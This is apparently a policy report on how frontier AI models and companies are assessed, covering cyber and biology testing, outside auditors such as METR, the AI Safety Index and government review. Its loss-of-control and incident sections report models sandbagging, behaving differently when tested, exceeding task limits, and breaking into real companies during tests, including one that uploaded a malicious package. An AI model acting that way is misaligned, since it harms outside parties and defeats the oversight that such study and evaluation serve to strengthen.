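Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the limits of this result. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, and no security team was watching the network or responding. A setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a model could break into a real company's network from outside and avoid detection. AISI nonetheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes a test may be able to do more than the test required.

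Tests on real software can give conflicting results for the same model. The private testing firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving current software and devices, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but solved none in the hardest class and did not break into any fully hardened target. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in tests by the company's own experts, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. The two groups may have chosen different targets or elicited the model's abilities differently. An assessor with both reports should give more weight to OpenAI's confirmed break-ins, since the model's failures may only reflect weaker testing by Irregular.

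To repeat this work, a rating body would need people who can build and defend a realistic network, and each developer would have to supply a version of its model without safeguards. The rating body would also have to keep some findings secret, because both Irregular and OpenAI saw the model discover real flaws that the software's makers had not yet fixed. Irregular left the technical details out of its public report for that reason, so readers have to take part of its findings on trust.

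### Biological misuse

Most tests of biological ability are sets of difficult questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, asks about problems in virology laboratories. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent on it, compared with 21.6 percent for human experts, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio, an independent evaluator, counted only the questions the model answered, so the score reflects the model's knowledge rather than what a member of the public could get from the model.

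A high score shows that a model knows a great deal, but policymakers need to know how much the model would help a novice. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested this by giving some novices access to AI models and others only the internet. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On the virology test alone, it raised their average score from 5.1 to 27.7 percent.

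A trial in a real laboratory found no such gain. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the best AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Both groups worked without instruction for eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI. Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent).

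So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for AI's effect ranges from cutting the chance of success by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. By a standard approximation, raising that chance to 80 percent would require about 310 people in each group, four times as many as the trial had. People with AI did get further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, which suggests a modest benefit.

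The result surprised specialists. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records to predict it. Hong and colleagues report that the predicted success rates were 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without it.

Several things could explain why the question sets and the laboratory trial gave different results. Written questions don't test whether someone can keep cells alive or notice when they look unhealthy, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Experts also write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Four in ten of the participants who had AI never uploaded a photograph of their work.

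If a project has five steps and AI raises the chance of completing each from 50 to 60 percent, the chance of completing all five rises from about 3 percent to 8 percent. The risk more than doubles, but a trial of 150 people would probably not detect the increase. If someone can't do one of the steps at all, help with the other four doesn't change the final result.

Another explanation is that the AI models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. On one task, the original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that a lack of practical skill was the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method, so up to 41 percent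 of those with a workable plan succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make the same mistakes, so the trial is good evidence about the models of mid-2025 but poor evidence about current ones.

Scientists at SecureBio, which employs some of the researchers behind the reanalysis, also doubt that inexperience will protect the public for long. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Only a new trial with current models could show how much these objections matter. For now, assessors have question sets that probably overstate how much help a novice would get and a trial that probably understates it.

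Laboratory trials are slow compared with AI releases. One of the trial's leaders, in an account published by METR (2026), says that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The leader proposes running a trial about every six months and using the results to check the question sets, which testers can run on every new model. The leader concedes that this works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published the weights. Assessing whether AI helps expert teams would be harder still, because experts are harder to recruit and there is no standard measure of success at novel research.

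Some of this work has to stay secret. A detailed list of the questions that stop people from making a pathogen, with correct answers, would help someone trying to make one. Leaked questions can also end up in training data, and a model may then score well from memory. One way to avoid this is to use facts that nobody has published. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test that asks a model to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments. Government testers may also want to base questions on classified knowledge of past weapons programmes, which only cleared staff could see.

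Secrecy makes a rating harder for outsiders to check. In the laboratory trial, an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication and approved it. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on that board. The Forum had no authority over the trial's design, but a permanent rating body would do better to give decisions about secrecy to people with no stake in the result.

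### Loss of control

A model that escaped its operators' control would need the ability to act alone for long periods and some tendency to act against their wishes. Testers measure the ability to act alone much as they measure hacking. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026) found that public models could complete tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with 50 percent success. Most of the tasks were in software. The length of task that models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, and at that rate it would be ten times as long in a year. The AI Security Institute has also built a benchmark for early signs that a model could copy itself to other computers.

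Testers measure the tendency by putting a model under pressure and watching what it does, for example by setting it an impossible task or refusing it a permission it needs. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would target security systems outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that, in independent tests, Astra sometimes exceeded the limits of its task.

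Even a model that passes every test may have rare failures that appear later, because customers use it far more than testers do. A model that oversteps once in every 1,000 tasks would usually pass 100 tests, but would overstep about 1,000 times in a million tasks.

Good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence of safety than a failed attempt at a dangerous task, because some models cheat on tests or behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model can carry out a dangerous task, and that a model with the ability would fail the test only 10 percent of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 2 percent. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model would act against its operators in real use, but that such a model would behave well in the test 80 percent of the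 time. If the model behaves well, the chance that it is untrustworthy drops only to about 17 percent.

The numbers are invented, but the gap between them is hard to close. Testers can check whether a model's failure is genuine by giving it more time and better tools, but nobody yet has an equally direct way to check whether its good behaviour is genuine. A model could also deliberately underperform, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) is experimenting with ways to detect this. AISI's recent work, listed on its website, includes tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research and how their surroundings affect their behaviour.

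These tests require access to more material than the others do, including training records, the model's reasoning as it worked, and logs of anything that went wrong while staff used it.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, models from several companies broke into real systems during security tests. For example, OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking ExploitGym, a benchmark for writing exploits. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it improved how it isolates and monitors its systems.

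Anthropic described four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) in which testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. CNN reported a similar break-in by a Meta model in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported three by a Google model in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

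These cases are useful evidence about behaviour because nobody had designed the situations to see what the models would do. They also show that tests of dangerous abilities need to be contained. AISI also made a configuration error when it set up Zero Energy, but it had cut off internet access, so the error distorted the result without exposing anyone else's network. Isolation makes a test somewhat less realistic, because real attackers use the internet, but that drawback is minor compared with a break-in at a company that never agreed to take part.

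Any law or industry scheme that adds testers would create more places where such an accident could happen. An accredited auditor should therefore have to show that its test systems stay sealed after a single mistake, and tell the affected company about any escape. A small auditing firm might not be able to afford this, which is a reason to have a few shared, well-protected laboratories.

### Why a single grade misleads

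A model's test results can change greatly with the test, the safeguards or the version of the model, as the table shows, so a grade can wrongly suggest that the model has one fixed level of danger.

| Model | What changed | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI received a newer version | Solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI lifted the cap on text per task | A time horizon with a very uncertain upper limit | Success too frequent to calculate one |
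| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI rebuilt a benchmark with recent flaws | 100% | 39% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biology filters off | OpenAI updated the model's own safeguards | Refused 2.1% of one set of high-risk requests | 100% |

*GPT-6 Astra*, by noze, compares the model's score of 100 percent on the original ExploitBench benchmark with its 39 percent on a version rebuilt with newer flaws. OpenAI rebuilt the benchmark because it feared that the model had seen some of the original material during training. The newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit, so the drop doesn't show how much the model had memorised. The original benchmark could no longer measure improvement, because Astra already had the maximum score.

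The biology result shows how quickly a finding can go out of date. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent its first findings to OpenAI four days later. It had tested a variant without the separate filters that normally screen conversations about biology, and found that the model rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. OpenAI supplied a corrected variant, and SecureBio finished its report on 13 November, four days before the launch. The pre-release review succeeded, but a grade based on the October variant would have been wrong by launch day, and a grade based only on the full product, which refused every request throughout, would have missed the weakness.

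An assessor also has to decide whether to grade the model with its safeguards or without them. Customers who use a model through its developer need the grade with safeguards. The grade without safeguards matters more if the model's weights are public or the main worry is that they will be stolen, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

Combining the three risks in one grade loses still more information. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that scored 5 for cyber-offence and 1 for each of the other risks would average 2.3. A model that scored 2, 2 and 3 would have the same average, although it might need much milder precautions.

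A grade given at release also comes too late for dangers that arise while only the company's staff use the model. OpenAI now runs a behavioural evaluation that can block even internal use of a model.

### The verdict that suits each risk

An assessor can rate a model on a scale, judge whether it has crossed a threshold that triggers agreed precautions, or review a developer's written safety argument. In a safety argument, the developer explains why it believes the risk is acceptably low and gives its evidence and assumptions, so that reviewers can look for weak points.

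A threshold suits cyber-offence best because the tests have clear outcomes, testers can repeat them, and a confirmed success is hard to dispute. OpenAI's policy already uses a threshold. A model reaches the policy's highest level, "Critical", if it can find and exploit serious flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, and by September it had concluded that the model had reached it. Meanwhile it delayed parts of the model's development and release. A public rule should likewise apply precautions as soon as testers can't rule the ability out, because more certainty may take weeks to obtain.

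Rating the safeguards against hacking would be more useful than rating the model's ability. Safeguards differ between companies, customers can compare them, and OpenAI is working with other companies on a common scale for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The scale would need to account for repeated attempts. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of getting past the model at least once, although other filters might then stop them.

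For biological misuse, a threshold is again the best choice, but assessors should treat it as a warning, not a measurement of risk. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far scores on such tests are from an estimate of real-world danger. A public rating would look more precise than it is, and might show malicious users which model to choose. A sensible rule would require strong safeguards once a model outperforms experts on restricted question sets, and would relax them only if laboratory trials with current models found little benefit to novices. The best models have already passed that point, so the rule would apply to them now, and the safeguards would wrongly block some questions from legitimate biologists.

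For loss of control, companies should write a safety argument, because a test score cannot show that a model will behave well in situations nobody has tested. The argument would have to cover what the model could do if it acted against its operators, what would stop it, and who would notice. It should be ready before the company's own staff start using the model. A company could still build a persuasive argument on weak evidence, so reviewers would need enough access to check its claims, as METR has begun to do with some developers. Reviewers should also agree in advance on findings, such as an unexplained break-in during a test, that would defeat the argument whatever else it contained.

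## How outside assessors have fared with AI companies

Outside assessors have so far examined AI companies mostly at the companies' invitation. METR, an evaluation non-profit, reviewed Anthropic's safety claims repeatedly in 2026 and published much of what it found. Other groups grade developers largely from public documents. None of these assessors can order a company to do anything, so they rely on persuasion and publicity.

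### METR's funding and personal ties

According to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), METR has said that it takes no money from frontier developers. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and they have given it access and free tokens (the units of text that developers charge for), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. METR has no fees to lose if it gives a harsh verdict, but a company could still withdraw its access, which would leave METR with much less to evaluate.

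In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that assessors need expertise in testing frontier models, including how tests go wrong. They should not own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

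Assessors can also have personal ties to the people they assess. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the conflict rules for accountants. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated someone they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

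Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the top companies. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked for developers are well suited to testing models.

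The trial of auditors in Gujarat suggests that who appoints and pays assessors matters more than who they are, since the same audit firms reported more truthfully once the factories no longer chose or paid them. METR is fairly independent in how it is paid, but less so in how it is appointed, because Anthropic chose it.

An assessor also has to protect what a company shows it. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May others probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A small non-profit may struggle to defend the secrets of several rich companies, so those companies have a legitimate reason to limit what it can take away.

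### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed parts of several of these reports and has also made its own assessments.

| Published in 2026 | Question | What METR saw | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Could Claude Opus 4.6 cause a catastrophe by automating research? | The February risk report and some non-public material | Very unlikely, but the report did not show this |
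| June | How capable is Claude Mythos 5? | The model itself and a little extra information | Probably unable to automate long research projects |
| October | Could misaligned models cause a catastrophe? | Anthropic's internal risk report | Risk probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| November | Is AI speeding up Anthropic's research? | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Models improving about twice as fast as before |

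In the May review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but criticised the evidence for it, especially a survey of staff who used the model. The survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

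METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. It had expected the same after an earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. For that review, METR (2026) examined an unredacted version from February and a revised one from March. These reviews probably made Anthropic's explanations more accurate, but they could not have delayed the model, because Anthropic had already released it.

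Some of the evidence in the May review remained private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished internal tests, monitoring and survey results. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

METR examined Mythos 5 only briefly before its release. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, so the tasks could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. It still misread some subtle instructions and made poor choices on an open-ended research task. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It said a more confident answer would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.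 The tests measured ability, so they were unlikely to reveal the recklessness the model showed when it reached a real system during a security test.

The October review covered misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's internal report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from its July models low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

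The reviewers were not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk, so their verdict is only weak evidence of safety: they might have reached the same one about a more dangerous model. The verdict may also go out of date quickly. The review appeared about three months after the period it covered, and at METR's estimated growth rate, the newest models could by then complete tasks nearly twice as long as at the end of that period.

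Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. A veto could still distort the public record, because readers see only the reviews that a company allows. If half of an assessor's 100 reviews were critical and a company blocked half of those, readers would see 75 reviews, only a third of them critical. METR's published reviews of Anthropic are critical enough to suggest that the company has not used its veto to block critical ones, though outsiders can't be sure.

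### Assessors inside the company

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced wider access for six METR employees, who received company equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). It can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, though, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports.

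Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had promised this access in September and compared it to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Gyges objects that METR is too small for the task and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The objection about authority is hard to answer, because a bank can't tell its supervisor to leave. An embedded assessor can still discover far more than one who only reads the company's report.

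METR's largest study of Anthropic mostly took place before the new terms began. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens from the company, mostly for data analysis.

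This amounted to about 28 weeks of one person's work. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, spends about 80 on a single site, with some 20 people working on each inspection for four weeks. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relied on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

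When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI. The study gave the public an independent estimate of how much AI was speeding up the development of more capable AI, but readers could see little of the evidence behind it.

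### Evidence that readers cannot check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and say whether they depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

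Readers therefore know roughly how much evidence was redacted but can't tell whether METR interpreted it correctly. This matters because much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

Redactions seem to increase as assessors get closer to commercially valuable information. Earlier in 2026, METR ran a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents inside these companies might operate outside their developers' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the cases it mentions, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. The study of Anthropic's research speed needed data that a competitor would want much more.

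Anthropic's redacted public report in August said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR also read a private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and said that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was literally consistent with the estimate, so only someone who had read the private version could see that it was misleading.

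METR also judged whether the acceleration had reached the "early warning" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. METR's review may have contributed, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Securities law can punish companies that mislead investors, so Anthropic had another strong reason to disclose carefully.

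Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks readers should not have to trust an assessor's judgement on difficult scientific questions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. The Center for Democracy and Technology similarly finds little agreement about which AI risks are most important or how they might arise. Cotra therefore wants assessors to spend less effort checking companies' claims and more effort producing evidence, and to publish as much of that evidence as they can.

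Publication would let outside scientists judge whether an assessor was competent or too friendly to the company. Cotra also wants developers to learn from each other's safety work. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share detailed information privately, so they mostly learn about each other's methods from public documents.

Anthropic's reason for redacting conflicts with this aim, because a detail that helps a competitor make its models safer may also help make them more capable. Anthropic could publish how it monitors its models and withhold how it trains them, but some evidence about research speed would reveal both. A second assessor could examine that evidence in private and publish only whether it agreed with METR. Readers would no longer have to rely on one team's judgement, but they would still have to trust the evidence itself.

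### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies without needing their permission. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies from A+ to F. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades on the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0.

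| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

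The letter grades can exaggerate small differences in score. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C by scoring 0.02 points below the 2.3 cutoff, and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. The two-point gap between Anthropic and xAI is much more informative.

The reviewers gave their lowest grades for existential safety, which covers companies' plans for keeping control of much more capable AI. No company scored above a D+ in this category. The reviewers also could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a dangerous release independently of its executives, and they recommended that OpenAI's leaders lose their power to overrule the company's safety advisers.

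The panel is independent of the companies in the usual sense. It consists mainly of academics, such as Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. But some members are campaigners, such as Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

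Some of the 37 indicators favour companies that cooperate with the institute or share its views. One measures whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack, so a low grade may partly reflect a company's failure to respond.

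Only four of the 37 indicators are model benchmarks. Most of the others concern documents and procedures, such as whether a company tests for dangerous abilities, protects whistleblowers or publishes a safety framework. The Index therefore rates the company rather than its models. A company with a very dangerous model can earn a fairly good grade by testing it thoroughly and publishing the results. Mistral finished last of the nine companies, but its models aren't necessarily the most dangerous. To rate the models, the institute would need the test laboratories, expert staff and developer access that METR and government testers use.

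It is also hard to show that the grades have changed what companies do. Between the winter and summer editions, one company's grade rose, four fell and three stayed the same. Two new indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, may have caused some of the falls. Meta, whose grade rose, published a more detailed safety framework, but so did Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The Future of Life Institute notes that legal deadlines in the United States and the EU were approaching. The law probably had more influence than the grades, since xAI updated its framework and still got an F.

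Grades might have more effect if someone attached consequences to them. An insurer could use the Index to set premiums, as the nuclear industry's insurer does with INPO's grades. But the insurer would probably want the grades for each area, since a company can weaken an important promise and keep the same overall grade. Anthropic kept its C+ even though the reviewers criticised it for abandoning a commitment to pause.

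### Whether companies kept their promises

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping eight voluntary commitments to the White House from 2023. The average was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Because the scores measured disclosure, a company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it would also have scored zero, and the public could not tell it from a careless one without an outside check.

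Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) were among the sixteen companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to set limits on the risks they would accept. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to publish a full safety framework. The reviewers also found that xAI had not linked breaches of its thresholds to its release decisions.

Even the companies with the best grades have weakened their promises to pause. The Index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a dangerous threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. One reviewer said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

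Anthropic had committed to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were acceptable, whatever its competitors did. It changed that commitment in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve. The critic Nathan Calvin later listed the change among criticisms of Anthropic's conduct. He also objected to a separate "frontier compliance framework" that he said was weaker and placed no binding limits on Anthropic's internal use of its models.

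*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility. Amodei argued more broadly that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, and that this works far better if Anthropic is at the frontier. He pointed to other costly decisions, such as delaying Mythos, filtering biological requests aggressively and supporting a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular.

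A promise to pause is only needed when a company has a strong reason not to stop, and the most obvious reason is that it would lose ground to competitors. A pause could make the world less safe if it let less careful companies take the lead, but outsiders can't rely on a promise that a company can drop because it would fall behind. Amodei's other examples show that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices for safety, but not what it would do if a future model failed the company's own safety review.

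Later in the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each proposal required leading companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time and on terms that others could verify. None of the companies committed to going first. The proposals also left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

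AI companies can slow down without a binding agreement when an incident is serious enough. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, after their models broke into outside systems in 2026. But the companies chose when to slow down and when to resume, and no outside assessor could have stopped them from resuming too early.

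## How government review of AI models has worked

In June 2026 the US government forced frontier models off the market, which no private assessor could do. It used export-control law because Congress had passed no law on the release of AI models. The European Union has had powers designed for this purpose since August, but by early December it had apparently not used them to restrict a model. The formal rules in the table are therefore only a rough guide to what governments do.

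| | US federal framework | United Kingdom | European Union | China | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Cyber ability above a secret threshold; closed models only | The developer agrees to a test | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or a Commission decision | Offering generative AI to the public in China | More than 10²⁶ training operations |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before wider release | Often before release | Company assesses before release; Commission can step in later | Before public launch | Company reports by the day of release |
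| Tester | Government agencies | Government staff | The developer; the Commission can also test | The developer or a firm it hires, then the regulator | The developer |
| Power to block | None in the framework | None | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No launch without a completed filing | None |
| Penalty | None in the framework | None | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Warnings and suspension, plus penalties under other laws | Up to $1 million per violation |
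| Publicity | Rules and results secret | Many results published | Full safety reports confidential | List of approved services | Company frameworks and reports public |

### CAISI

The American testing office opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and said it would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Its third and current name dates from 2026 and refers to "Super Intelligence".

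CAISI tests companies' models by agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed up in August 2024, and AI Law Wiki (2026) records that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. CAISI has no power of its own to delay a release.

Its staff found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). An attack that used the flaws worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is good evidence that voluntary testing can improve a product when the repair is quick and cheap, but little evidence of what a company would do if the repair took six months.

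CAISI has much less money than its work requires. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A $1.9 million laboratory trial like the one that tested novices' work in biology would use nearly a fifth of CAISI's budget. If the office needed 120 specialists to keep up with five developers that release models quickly, its entire budget would pay each specialist about $83,000 and leave nothing for computing power. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the office needs close to $100 million a year.

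CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute is now acting director.

The office used to publish some of its findings, including a critical evaluation in September 2025 of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose weights anyone can download and test. It later stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. Partners still publish some technical work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark that the data company Scale released in October to help agencies judge the risk of a model's use in chemistry. Outsiders can use a public benchmark to see how officials might test a model, but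 they can't see the results of the officials' own tests.

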